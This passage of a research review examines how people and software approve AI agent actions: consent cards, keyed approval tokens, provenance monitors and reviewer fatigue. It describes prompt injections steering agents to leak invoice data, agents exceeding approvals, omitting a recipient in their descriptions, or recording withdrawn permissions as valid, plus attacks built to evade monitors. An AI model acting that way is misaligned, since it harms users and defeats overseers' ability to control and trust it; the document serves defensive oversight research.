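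Jiang and colleagues' defense instead monitors the whole page while the agent plans. If it detects a relevant change, it cancels the action and alerts the user. This reduces the unprotected interval from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second. It can't remove the interval, because browsers have no standard way to freeze a page, check it and click in one step. A server can close the gap by checking the order's version when it receives the click.

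### Showing the reviewer the real action

A binding to the right call does little good if the reviewer saw a misleading description of it. Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, proposes a standard called consent integrity, which has four conditions:

- Trusted software writes the description from the action itself, not from the agent's account of it.
- The description includes the facts that matter for security, such as where data will go and what the action will permanently delete.
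- The agent can't alter the approval screen or answer the request itself.
- Only the action that the reviewer saw can run under the approval.

For order 123, the company's software would build the approval request from the pending call and the order system's records. The request would show the customer's name, the lamp, the $40 refund and the order's version. The agent's explanation can appear in a separate area, labeled as the agent's.

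A reviewer's decision can depend on whether the description of an action comes from the agent or from the actual call. In a test by Kodathala and colleagues, an agent's description of a pending email left out a second recipient. All 15 language models acting as reviewers approved the email when they saw this description, but refused it when they saw a card built from the actual call. Across the full set of tests, such cards raised the share of harmful requests that the models caught from 30% to 98%. The models also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, mostly because of placeholder text in the test material. The tests had no human reviewers, so the figures don't show how well employees would do with either display.

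Their system shows the card on the user's phone, and the user approves it with a passkey, a cryptographic key kept on the device. In these experiments, the phone added no measurable protection over a trusted confirmation window on the agent's own computer. The phone should help more if someone takes control of that computer. For an ordinary support desk, a good card in the company's existing software seems a better first step than adding the phone.

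In a browser, a page's owner controls the label on each button, so the labels can mislead. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes a system that takes the recipient, amount and destination from the form the browser is about to submit. The system displays these details on a card in the browser's own interface, where the page can't change them, and compares them with the pending action again before it runs. In tests with five models, the attack success rate fell from 68–100% to zero. The agents completed 78% of legitimate tasks, and the card wrongly blocked none. Software played the part of the user in these tests too.

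Weng distinguishes whether a display is accurate from whether the supervisor understands it. Someone can read a correct card and still not notice that $200 is too much for a lamp.

### The same command with wider effects

Checks on order 123 can work because the order system can calculate what a cancellation will do. For many commands, the harness has much less information about the effects. Suppose a coding agent asks to run `bash setup.sh` to prepare a new project. The approval prompt shows only that command, but the script might install three packages, change the user's shell settings and delete an old database.

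If a reviewer approves `bash setup.sh` and the agent then changes the command to `bash deploy.sh`, software can detect the change by comparing the text. This comparison doesn't help if the reviewer didn't know that `setup.sh` deletes the database, because every field still matches the approval record when the agent runs it.

If the record includes a digest of the script, any edit to `setup.sh` after the approval causes a mismatch, and the harness can ask again. But the digest doesn't show the reviewer what the original script does, and it doesn't cover packages that the script downloads when it runs.

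Commands with hidden effects can cause harm. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) examined 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 52 of them, a contributing cause was a filter that judged a command by its text rather than by what it did to files. The reports can't show how often this happens, because people rarely report commands that worked.

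Before asking for approval, Weng's prototype opens the script behind a command such as `bash setup.sh` and looks for network access, deletions and other significant actions. If it can't determine what the script will do, it labels the command "uninspectable" and asks the user. However, its list of trusted programs still lets some harmful commands through.

Weng tested the prototype on a public catalogue of 1,330 ways to misuse ordinary Unix programs. It allowed 10.0% without a prompt, all through programs on its trusted list. It also labelled 87.0% of 28,798 normal commands uninspectable, which would interrupt a developer far too often for everyday use. A shorter trusted list would let fewer harmful commands through but cause even more prompts.

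Zhong and colleagues move the review to after the command runs. Their file system, YoloFS, holds an agent's changes in a temporary layer until the user accepts them. The user of `setup.sh` would then see a list of changed and deleted files instead of two words. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects. In the other three, the changes stayed in the temporary layer, where the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and needed less input from the user. This approach works well for files, but it can't undo a sent email or a leaked password.

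### A keyed approval token

Wang (2026), in *Approval Laundering*, tested how much a detailed approval record can prevent. The study covers cases in which Claude Code, without any attacker, did more than a person had approved or used an approval outside its original context. Wang's remedy is a token, a code that software calculates from seven fields and a secret key:

- the person who approved
- the agent
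- the session
- the tool
- a digest of the arguments
- the scope, meaning the command or pattern of commands that the approval covers
- the expiry time

Before each call, a hook recalculates the code from the current values and looks for a matching token. If the agent or session has changed, the codes differ and the hook blocks the call. The agent can't produce a valid code for other values without the key. In the prototype, the agent's user account could read the file containing the key, so a company would need to keep the key under a separate account or in a dedicated secrets service.

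Wang had already recorded 118 runs of Claude Code, and replayed their tool calls through the token check to see which calls it would have blocked.

| How the action could exceed the approval | Runs where it did, without the token | With the token |
|---|---|---|
| Another agent uses the approval | 18 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| Another session uses the approval | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| A command within an approved pattern has wider effects | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
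| An exactly approved command has wider effects | 9 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| The agent uses a different tool | 0 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| The description omits the file that the command affects | 2 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

The token stopped every use by another agent or session. The session result is less certain, because Claude Code's saved rules don't record a session and Wang had to insert a made-up earlier one. In six further live runs, three with another agent and three with another session, the token check blocked every such attempt. None of those runs finished its task, and Wang didn't test whether the check would let a properly authorised helper agent or later session through. A company that adopted the token would need to know whether authorised helpers can get through before it let the support agent delegate work.

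The token did almost nothing to prevent wider effects. For example, a developer may approve a command that commits changes to a project, but the project's settings may first add every edited file to the commit. The check still allows the command because the command, agent and session all match the token. The token stopped only one run, in which the agent had changed the request by adding a second command to the approved one.

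The seven fields also leave out the state of the target. If the support agent used this token for order 123, the check would still allow the $200 refund even if the order had changed since approval, so the company would need to add the order's version. For a saved pattern such as `npm run test *`, the digest covers the pattern and not the exact command, which nobody knows at approval.

In Wang's tests, the scripts that caused the wider effects were already in the project at the time of approval, so checking whether its files had changed since then wouldn't have prevented those effects. Wang suggests inspecting the scripts before granting approval, but hasn't tested this. A sandbox can limit the damage even if the reviewer doesn't know what the scripts contain.

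## Can acceptable steps add up to something the user forbade?

Even if every action runs exactly as approved, the actions together can produce a result the user ruled out. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) give an accounting example in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only summary totals to an external auditor. A prompt injection in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into `report.csv`. The agent then asks for approval to send `report.csv` to the auditor.

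The request looks fine on its own. The agent is allowed to use the email tool, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unsurprising. A digest of the attachment would only confirm that the file being sent is the approved one. To see the problem, a reviewer has to connect the attachment with the rows that went into it and a restriction the user stated several steps earlier, but the request shows only the attachment.

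Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative authorisation failure. By contrast, a local violation, such as an email to a prohibited address, is visible in the call itself. The invoice case also differs from a command with hidden effects, like `bash setup.sh`, because the email does exactly what the request describes. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agent Approval Laundering* that one approved command can set off effects that its approval record omits.

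### Small permissions that add up

The simplest cumulative failures involve amounts. Suppose the support agent may refund up to $50 at a time without asking, but the company wants a supervisor to approve anything above $100 per order. Three $40 refunds on order 123 would each pass a check on the individual amount, and the customer would receive $120. A check that keeps a running total for the order would stop the third refund.

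Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, tested this difference with an agent that shared calendar information. Each action was permitted on its own, but in 22 of 60 runs the agent, running Qwen3-30B, disclosed more in total than the user had agreed to. With a guard that compared each action with the declared purpose, it still did so in 20 of 60 runs. A guard that tracked the total disclosed so far prevented every such disclosure and blocked none of 120 harmless control runs. With Gemma-4, the agent never exceeded the limit even without a guard, so the failure rate depends heavily on the model.

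Software can enforce a numeric limit by keeping a running total. A rule such as "summary totals only" restricts what a file may contain, so software can enforce it only if it has a record of where the contents came from.

### Tracing where a file came from

Hossain and colleagues propose a monitor that runs outside the agent and works in five steps.

1. A recorder logs each tool call with its actual arguments, the files and people involved, and the observed effect. It doesn't use the agent's own account of its work.
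2. A tracker turns these events into a graph. Its links show which files came from which others, where the agent copied them and who gained access.
3. Each new file inherits the ancestry of all its inputs.
4. Before a consequential action, the monitor works out the action's effect in light of the graph and compares that effect with the user's policy.
5. It returns one of three verdicts: allowed, violation or unknown.

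The rule in step 3 is:

L(new file) ⊇ L(input 1) ∪ L(input 2) ∪ … ∪ L(input k)

L stands for a file's ancestry, the set of sources it may contain. Under the rule, a new file's ancestry includes at least every source in its inputs' ancestries.

Suppose the agent writes `report.csv` from `invoices.csv` and a blank template. The ancestry of `invoices.csv` is {raw invoice rows} and the template's is {report template}, so the ancestry of `report.csv` includes both. If the agent then renames the file or copies it through two other files, the raw rows stay in its ancestry. When the agent submits a request to email the file, the monitor detects that this would send material from the raw rows to the auditor. The monitor doesn't have to detect the prompt injection, so it would also catch an agent that copied the rows by mistake.

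The monitor returns "unknown" when the graph is incomplete. For example, the agent might send the invoices to an outside conversion service and get a file back without any record of what the service did. Hossain and colleagues keep this verdict separate so that missing evidence isn't treated as proof of safety or as a detected violation. In the version they tested, a gate blocks both violations and unknowns.

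### Too much ancestry, or too little

The permitted summary also comes from the raw rows. If the agent adds up the invoices and saves the result as `totals.csv`, the ancestry rule marks that file just as it marks `report.csv`. The monitor therefore compares "summary totals only" with how the agent produced each file, since it summed the rows for `totals.csv` but copied them for `report.csv`. This is fairly easy if a spreadsheet tool does the calculation and the recorder logs the formula. If the model reads the rows and types the totals itself, the log shows only that it read the rows and wrote a file, so the monitor has to inspect the contents or return "unknown".

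Without a way to clear such files, more and more harmless work ends up marked as sensitive, a problem known as label creep. Gregory, Domico and colleagues simulated teams of agents in which nothing could remove a label (*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, 2026). Changing how the agents were connected, or giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them, slowed the spread but couldn't stop it.

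Some inherited labels are wrong because a model doesn't use everything it reads. In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined model calls in open-source programs and found that 12–14% of the inputs did not influence the output. Their tool uses the model's internal attention values to estimate which inputs mattered. In a test with an agent, it removed about half of the unnecessary labels. In exchange, it occasionally misses a real connection, at a rate the researchers set at about 1% in their main tests.

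Tracking can also miss a source that influenced the result. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, describe an agent that saves a confidential forecast in its memory and uses it in a report three days later. Unless the system also saves a record of where the forecast came from, the report appears to have no sensitive source. They also point out that a text can change what an agent decides to do without any of the text's words appearing in the result.

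Pandey and colleagues show that in some such cases no monitor that checks only one run can work properly. In their example, an assistant may tell others when its user is free but may not reveal why a slot is busy. The assistant offers slot 10 when the busy slot holds an ordinary meeting, and slot 11 when it holds a confidential interview. Both slots are free, and a well-behaved assistant could have offered either, so a monitor that never blocks acceptable behaviour must allow both runs. Only a comparison of the two runs shows that the confidential reason affected the offer.

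They confirmed this with nine language models as judges. When the models judged one action at a time, eight never blocked either run. When they saw both runs together, eight flagged the problem every time, and the ninth did so in 17 of 30 trials. A developer can prevent this leak more directly by giving the component that proposes times only the free and busy slots, without the reasons.

### How well the monitor worked

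Hossain and colleagues tested their monitor on 24 attack scenarios and 24 matching harmless ones, none of which they had used in development. They ran each scenario five times per model, with and without the gate. Without the gate, the system approved every request.

| Agent's model | Gate | Malicious runs with an unsafe effect | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Off | 52 of 120 | 104 of 120 |
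| Llama-3.1-8B | On | 6 of 120 | 100 of 120 |
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 58 of 120 | 110 of 120 |
| Qwen3-8B | On | 7 of 120 | 106 of 120 |

The gate prevented almost nine in ten unsafe effects, but each model completed four fewer legitimate tasks with it. Both models are small, with about eight billion parameters, and newer commercial models resist prompt injection much better. The figures of 52 and 58 therefore don't predict how often a current product would go wrong. The reduction is more informative, because the gate doesn't rely on the model to behave well. But the test repeated 24 scenarios five times, which is much weaker evidence than 120 different attacks would be.

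In a separate test on Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers removed parts of the monitor. The full version caught 69 of 80 cumulative violations, compared with 48 without the links between files and 16 without its memory of earlier steps. When the monitor no longer compared actions with the user's policy, it caught 30, and false alerts rose from 5 to 15 in 120 harmless cases. A general warning about sensitive actions would therefore be a poor substitute for the user's own restriction.

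The monitor also needs complete records. With part of the telemetry missing, it caught 51 of the 80 violations (63.8%), down from 86.2% with full records. Unsafe effects with the gate on rose only from 6 to 8 in 120 runs, probably because the gate also blocks unknowns. Completion of legitimate work fell more, from 83.3% to 76.7%. An organisation whose agent uses many outside tools should expect such gaps, since it can't see what happens on a supplier's server. Attacks designed to evade the monitor led to more unsafe effects than missing telemetry did, in 12 of 120 runs, although the monitor caught 60 of the 80 violations.

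### Four ways to ask for approval

Hossain and colleagues also studied whether people make better decisions when they can see this evidence. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. Each person decided on 12 requests, six of them malicious, for a total of 960 decisions.

| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time | Workload score |
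|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds | 27.3 |
| The same, plus the exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds | 31.6 |
| The same, plus the user's restriction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds | 44.3 |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds | 43.0 |

The fourth interface, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, is the researchers' own design. It adds a sentence on the combined effect of the steps and highlights the events behind it, so the reviewer doesn't have to find the connection alone. All of its facts are already in the log, and it gives no verdict.

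Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 percentage points between the first interface and the log, and by another 8.3 points with the ledger. The evidence for the second drop is weak. After adjusting for differences such as task type and workflow length, the researchers estimated a reduction of 7.9 points, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, which is consistent with no effect. The ledger saved about five seconds per decision compared with the log, but reviewers still took twice as long as with the short description.

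If the ledger works by connecting steps, it should help most with cumulative violations. It reduced unsafe approvals from 29 to 22 of 80 for cumulative violations and from 10 to 7 of 40 for local ones, nearly the same improvement in percentage points. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 with either interface. The groups are small, but there is little sign in these results that the ledger helps most where its designers hoped it would.

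Half the requests in the study were malicious, while in ordinary work nearly all requests would be legitimate. If 10 in 1,000 requests were malicious and people approved both kinds at the rates in the table, the ledger would stop about one more unsafe action than the log and lead reviewers to refuse about 16 more legitimate ones. That could be worthwhile for confidential invoices but not for routine emails. The approval rates would probably change too, since people who rarely see a bad request tend to approve out of habit.

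### What a reviewer should see

The ledger's design has four parts, which a company could adopt without replacing its approval screen. For the invoice file, they would look like this.

| Part | What the reviewer sees | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Original restriction | "Summary totals only", in the user's own words | The stored instruction |
| Exact action | Email `report.csv` to the auditor's address | The pending tool call |
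| Combined consequence | The email would send a file made from raw invoice rows to the auditor | The monitor |
| Checkable evidence | Links to the steps that selected the rows and wrote the file, with any gaps marked | The event record |

The restriction has to be stored where the model can't change it. Yue's email agent lost its instruction when the harness summarised a long conversation, and *Governance Decay* (2026) describes this as a general weakness of rules that exist only in the model's context. Its remedy is to keep such rules separate from the text that the harness summarises. This works only for rules that someone has written down clearly enough to quote.

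A summary can also add permissions that nobody gave. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, studied the notes that agents write for themselves when their context fills up. False permissions appeared in 0.1% of the notes from one small model and 1.3% from another. In one case, a person had approved a change and then withdrawn the approval, but the agent still recorded the approval as valid in its note. Chu resumed the task from that note four times, and the agent made the change in two of those runs. It never did so after Chu replaced the false sentence with neutral text. An approval screen that took the user's wishes from such a note would show the reviewer the same error.

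Ordinary prompts omit the consequence more often than any other part. Zhong and colleagues found that in 31 of their 290 reports of file misuse, an approval prompt had shown a command without its effect on files. A useful request for the third refund on order 123 would list the two earlier refunds and show that this one brings the total to $120, above the company's $100 limit.

One sentence may be too short when the material has passed through several files. Hossain and colleagues suggest using a small diagram or a step-by-step account instead. For example, the screen could show that rows from `invoices.csv` went into `draft.csv` and then into `report.csv`. They haven't tested whether this would lower the rate of mistaken approvals, which was 7 in 30.

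### When the summary is wrong

Stating the consequence clearly saves the reviewer work, but it can also discourage them from checking. If the monitor missed the copying step, the screen might show that `report.csv` came from a totals sheet, and the reviewer would have less reason to open the file than if the screen gave no origin. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that people who rely on automated systems tend to overlook problems the system fails to flag. Hossain and colleagues showed participants only correct statements, so the 24.2% rate of unsafe approvals assumes a monitor that makes no mistakes. Their actual monitor missed 7 of 120 violations outright and returned "unknown" for another 6.

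*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the effect of wrong summaries. Twelve employees of a technology company judged whether an agent had answered questions correctly. One interface listed the task's requirements, linked each to the evidence and put a green tick beside those the agent had apparently met. Participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly changed (77% compared with 73%). When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with this interface and 3.6 with the ordinary one. The ticks were based on the agent's own reasoning, so a requirement that the agent wrongly concluded it had met still got a tick.

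The ledger avoids two of these problems, because it draws on recorded events instead of the agent's reasoning and doesn't mark an action as acceptable. It still depends on people examining and understanding the evidence. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) reports a study of 36 people using a coding agent, in which the researchers hid defects in some of the agent's work. In 35 of the 71 tasks with a hidden defect, participants produced evidence that exposed it, but in five of those 35 they didn't recognise what the evidence meant. They failed to fix 43 of the defects, and in 34 of those cases they were confident that the code was right.

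Adding more explanation is not a reliable remedy. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found that 80 online workers relied too much on a model's explanations when these were wrong. Showing them arguments for both sides reduced this overreliance, but they still did no better than people using a search engine.

A reviewer is most useful when the screen shows which evidence the monitor lacks. Hossain and colleagues suggest that the gate continue to block clear violations but send unknown cases to a person, with the missing evidence listed. If a file had passed through the outside conversion service, the screen could show that there is no record of what the service did and that the file may still contain raw invoice rows. The reviewer could then open the attachment and check for them.

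## Do people catch dangerous requests, and how often should they be asked?

Half of the requests in the four-interface study by Hossain and colleagues were malicious, far more than a developer would see in ordinary work. To measure how well people review when nearly every request is harmless, researchers have to insert a dangerous request among routine ones and count how many people refuse it.

### One dangerous command in a routine session

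Anthropic published such a study in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the answer. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

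Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. With a sample of this size, the rate for similar testers is probably between 12% and 16%. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated classifier that reviews commands in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and its rate did not change with session length.

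Anthropic also reports that the automated reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused six that the reviewer had allowed. If the reviewer blocked 937 commands in total, then the reviewer and the testers both caught 137, leaving 110 that neither caught.

| | Automated reviewer blocked it | Automated reviewer allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
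| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the tester or the software reviewer could have stopped a command, together they would have caught 943, or 89.6%. That is only 0.6 percentage points more than the reviewer caught alone, partly because both tended to miss the same commands. Testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the reviewer blocked, but only 5.2% of those it allowed (six of 116), probably because those commands looked harmless to people. At their average rate, testers would have caught about 16 of the 116.

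The study tested people on a task that suits software, since the danger was visible in the text of the command. It didn't measure how often people catch mistakes that only they can recognise, such as cancelling order 123 when the customer meant order 132.

### How far the result applies

Anthropic was testing its own product and used the result to argue for making auto mode the default. Its announcement doesn't include the list of commands, or how many harmless commands the testers and the automated reviewer refused. Refusals of harmless commands matter because a reviewer that refused everything would catch every dangerous command but be useless.

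The testers also weren't working on their own code, so they had nothing to lose if a project was destroyed, and people may reasonably be less careful in that setting. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of software practitioners who use agents, 82.2% of those who answered the permission questions said they were more likely to grant a request in a controlled or isolated environment. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. The 13.6% is good evidence that people can miss an obvious danger, but it doesn't reliably estimate how often developers would approve the deletion of their own work.

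Fatigue is a likely cause of the fall from 17% to 5%, but differences between the testers could account for part of it. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Someone who reaches a fiftieth prompt may click faster than others, or may work in a way that produces more prompts. Anthropic doesn't explain how the vendor chose when to make the swap or how many testers were in each group.

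People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In it, 113 US residents from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of this overreach, more than four times the rate in Anthropic's study.

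Several differences probably help explain the gap. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount, whereas a coding agent's prompt may show only a command. More than a third of the actions were overreach, so participants regularly saw doubtful requests. The session also ended after 18 prompts, long before the point where Anthropic's testers did worst.

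People's answers also depended on the action the agent proposed. Among people asked to approve each action, 79% refused to let the agent post publicly that the user was travelling, but only 12% refused an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. So some of the overreach counted as "missed" was help that people were happy to accept. A wrongly cancelled order is closer to the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study, because hardly anyone would want it.

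### What a 97% approval rate can show

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and considers this a sign that many click through by reflex. But the approval rate depends mostly on what the agent requests, and a careful reviewer should also approve nearly every request if nearly all of them are safe.

Suppose a support agent makes 1,000 requests, five of which are dangerous. A perfect reviewer would approve 99.5%. A reviewer who refuses those five and 25 harmless requests they would rather handle differently approves 97%. A reviewer who pays no attention and refuses 30 requests at random also approves 97%, but will most likely miss all five dangerous ones. The approval rate therefore doesn't show whether a reviewer catches dangerous requests. Anthropic's experiment is better evidence because it included a command that every tester should have refused.

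Anthropic contrasts the 97% with the 39% of Claude's plans that users reject. This shows that the same users will push back when they have a reason to. But a plan describes a whole approach in ordinary language, and users often have opinions about the approach, so a rejection may only mean "use the other library". A request to run one command gives users much less to disagree with, so the rejection rates would differ even if they read both equally carefully.

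Concern about reflexive approval is older than AI agents. Salerno and colleagues cite studies which found that people paid limited attention to Android permissions and had limited understanding of them, and that repeated exposure to security warnings can reduce attention, an effect called habituation. Their own survey suggests that something similar happens with agents. Of the 107 people who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One of the 18 practitioners they interviewed complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

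Most of these practitioners say they check risky requests more carefully. In the survey, 76.6% reported doing so for requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% for unexpected requests. This is sensible if people can recognise a risky request at a glance. The testers' 13.6% casts doubt on that, although the two groups worked under different conditions and people tend to overrate their own care.

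Records of real work show a similar trend. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examined people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. As they gained experience, the share of reviews ending in approval rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while the share requesting changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Reviewers may have grown careless, but the agents may also have improved, or the reviewers may have learned which changes needed a close look. The change in approvals alone doesn't show which explanation is right, for the same reason that Claude Code's 97% doesn't.

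### When fatigue leads people to turn off the prompts

A tired reviewer can also turn off approval prompts, and public reports of damaged files suggest that this is a large part of the problem. Zhong and colleagues studied 290 such reports from February 2024 to March 2026 and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had chosen to approve actions automatically and saw no prompt. The 105 also include the 31 reports of prompts that hid a command's effect on files, at least six of which also involved automatic approval.

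In most of these 105 cases, no warning appeared. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to prompts that are too frequent and too uninformative. In one report, a user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its delete protection so that the agent could clear out duplicate files. The protection stayed off after that task, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

The reports can't show how often approvals fail, because people post about lost files but rarely about refusing a bad command. The study also can't establish that fatigue led all 80 users to turn off the prompts, since some may just have wanted to work faster. Weaknesses in the harness were a more common cause than user review, contributing to 218 reports. The model's mistakes contributed to 168, and many reports had more than one cause.

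A missed approval can matter because the damage may be hard to undo. In the cases where the researchers could determine whether the user recovered, 40% involved some permanent loss, 29% took considerable effort to repair and 31% were easy to fix.

### Supervising an agent is different from doing the task

An attentive reviewer can still miss a mistake because the agent's actions direct where they look. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied this with dark patterns, web designs that steer users into choices they might not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box. The 22 participants each completed eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator on eight others. In the supervised tasks, they watched a recording of the agent and could pause it, let it continue or skip the task.

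Supervision helped overall. The paper's text reports that people avoided more manipulation in 14 of 16 types of dark pattern, but its table shows improvement in ten, no difference in four and a worse result in two. The largest gain was for harmful default settings, which people avoided 33% of the time when acting alone and 80% when supervising. For forced registration, where a site demands an account, avoidance fell from 40% to 25%. Each figure comes from only about 11 people, so one or two decisions could change it noticeably.

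The improvement came largely from caution. People often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions, even if they hadn't spotted the manipulation. That is a good instinct, but it was easy to follow in this study because participants lost nothing by ending a task.

Supervisors also reported noticing no dark pattern in 66% of tasks, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had selected and missed manipulation elsewhere on the page, which Tang and colleagues call attentional tunnelling. For order 123, an employee might check every detail of the cancellation page and never notice that the customer has a second order with the same lamp.

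Participants almost always examined an action when the agent explicitly asked them to confirm it, for instance before placing an order. A well-timed question can therefore draw attention to an action, but the reviewer still needs to see enough of its context.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people also trust a sensible-looking process too readily. In the first of their three studies, 12 employees of a technology company used an agent to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common error, in six attempts, was that the agent estimated the youth price after failing to find it. Three participants noticed this, but none of them got the correct total.

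In the second study, which also had 12 participants, people recognised 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% when they saw a list of requirements and assumptions. Each display was tested with different tasks, so harder questions may explain some of the gap. People's explanations of their mistakes are more telling, since many who accepted a wrong answer said the agent's steps had seemed reasonable. The improved interface in the third study didn't solve this problem, because it made people more confident in the wrong answers they accepted.

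Confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether someone has reviewed a request properly. The time they spent on it is a somewhat better one. In the study of hidden coding defects by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants who fixed a defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, while those who missed it spent 5.8 minutes. Some of the extra time went on the repair, so the difference doesn't prove that slower reading catches more defects.

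In the same study, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the task came immediately after one with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The groups are small, but the results suggest that a visible failure makes people more alert and that the effect may fade after a single success. A reviewer who has seen 50 safe commands in a row is probably much less likely to notice a dangerous one.

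### When a check saves time

If each question uses up some of the user's attention, it matters when the agent asks. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a scheduling problem. An agent carries out a task in several steps, each of which may go wrong. An early mistake can spoil all the later steps if the user checks only at the end, but checking after every step could take as much effort as doing the task without the agent.

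The model looks for the schedule with the shortest expected completion time. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step i, and the next check comes after step j. The expected time from there to the end of the task is:

T(i, j) = C + P(no error) × R(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [D(m) + F + A(m) + R(m − 1)]

The sum runs over every step m from i + 1 to j. The symbols stand for the following times:

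- C is the time the user needs for the check.
- R(k) is the shortest expected time to finish the task once everything up to step k is correct.
- D(m) is the time to look through the steps after i until the user finds the error at m.
- F is the time to explain the correction.
- A(m) is the time the agent needs to redo steps m to j.

The first part of the formula covers the check, which always takes time. The second covers a check that finds nothing wrong, after which the agent continues from step j. The third covers every place where the first error could be. The probabilities come from multiplying the success rates of the steps. If each step succeeds with probability p, the chance that the first error is two steps after the last check is p × (1 − p). A computer then works backwards from the end of the task to find the best next check for each possible starting point.

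In one task from Zhou and colleagues' experiment, an agent fills a shopping cart in eight steps. Each step succeeds 87.5% of the time and takes the agent 20 seconds to redo. The chance of completing all eight steps correctly is 34%, and the chance of at least one error in the first four is 41%. A check after step 4 that catches such an error saves the agent from repeating steps 5 to 8, which would take 80 seconds. On average, the check saves about 33 seconds of repeated work (41% of 80), so it saves time overall if the user can complete it in less than that.

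The same check is harder to justify with a more reliable agent. If each step succeeded 99% of the time, the chance of an early error would be about 4%, and the check would save only about three seconds on average.

Zhou and colleagues tested their schedule with 48 people on shopping, image editing and a cooking game. The schedule reduced average completion time from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds (13.5%) compared with a single check at the end. Each check also took 38% less time, because users only had to consider the latest steps. Of the participants, 81% preferred the schedule.

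Intermediate checks cut the time by about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. By then, the earlier checks had found nothing wrong, and there was little work to redo.

The measured saving probably overstates the gain in ordinary use. Every run in the comparison contained an error, and each participant did one extra error-free run so they wouldn't always expect a mistake. At the success rates the researchers assumed, about a third of real runs would have no error, and in those the extra checks would only add time. Many agents in late 2026 are also far more reliable than the ones these figures are based on, which completed about 30% of multi-step tasks.

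For consequential actions, the model has two larger limitations. It assumes that a check always reveals an error, but participants failed to identify one in five of 40 trials in the researchers' preliminary study. It also counts only time, so the worst outcome it can represent is having to redo the work. An agent can redo a shopping cart, but it can't take back an email or recover a deleted database that has no backup. Zhou and colleagues suggest accounting for more than time and requiring a check before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent seems.

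### When the question is worth the interruption

A simple rule can take account of harm and of imperfect reviewers. It is worth asking when

P × L × D > C

P is the probability that the action would cause harm, L is the loss if it does, D is the chance that the reviewer catches it, and C is the cost of the interruption. The left side is the average loss that asking prevents.

Suppose an agent wants to run a script on a company's order database. A mistake would cost $10,000, and asking for approval costs $0.50, roughly a minute of an employee's time at $30 an hour. If the employee has a 17% chance of catching a harmful script, asking is worthwhile when the probability of harm is above 0.50 ÷ (10,000 × 0.17), or about 1 in 3,400. If the employee has only a 5% chance of catching it, the threshold rises to 1 in 1,000.

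The table repeats the calculation for other detection rates and for a mistaken $120 refund on order 123. The dollar amounts are illustrative. The 17% and 5% come from Anthropic's study, and the 60% is close to Yan's result.

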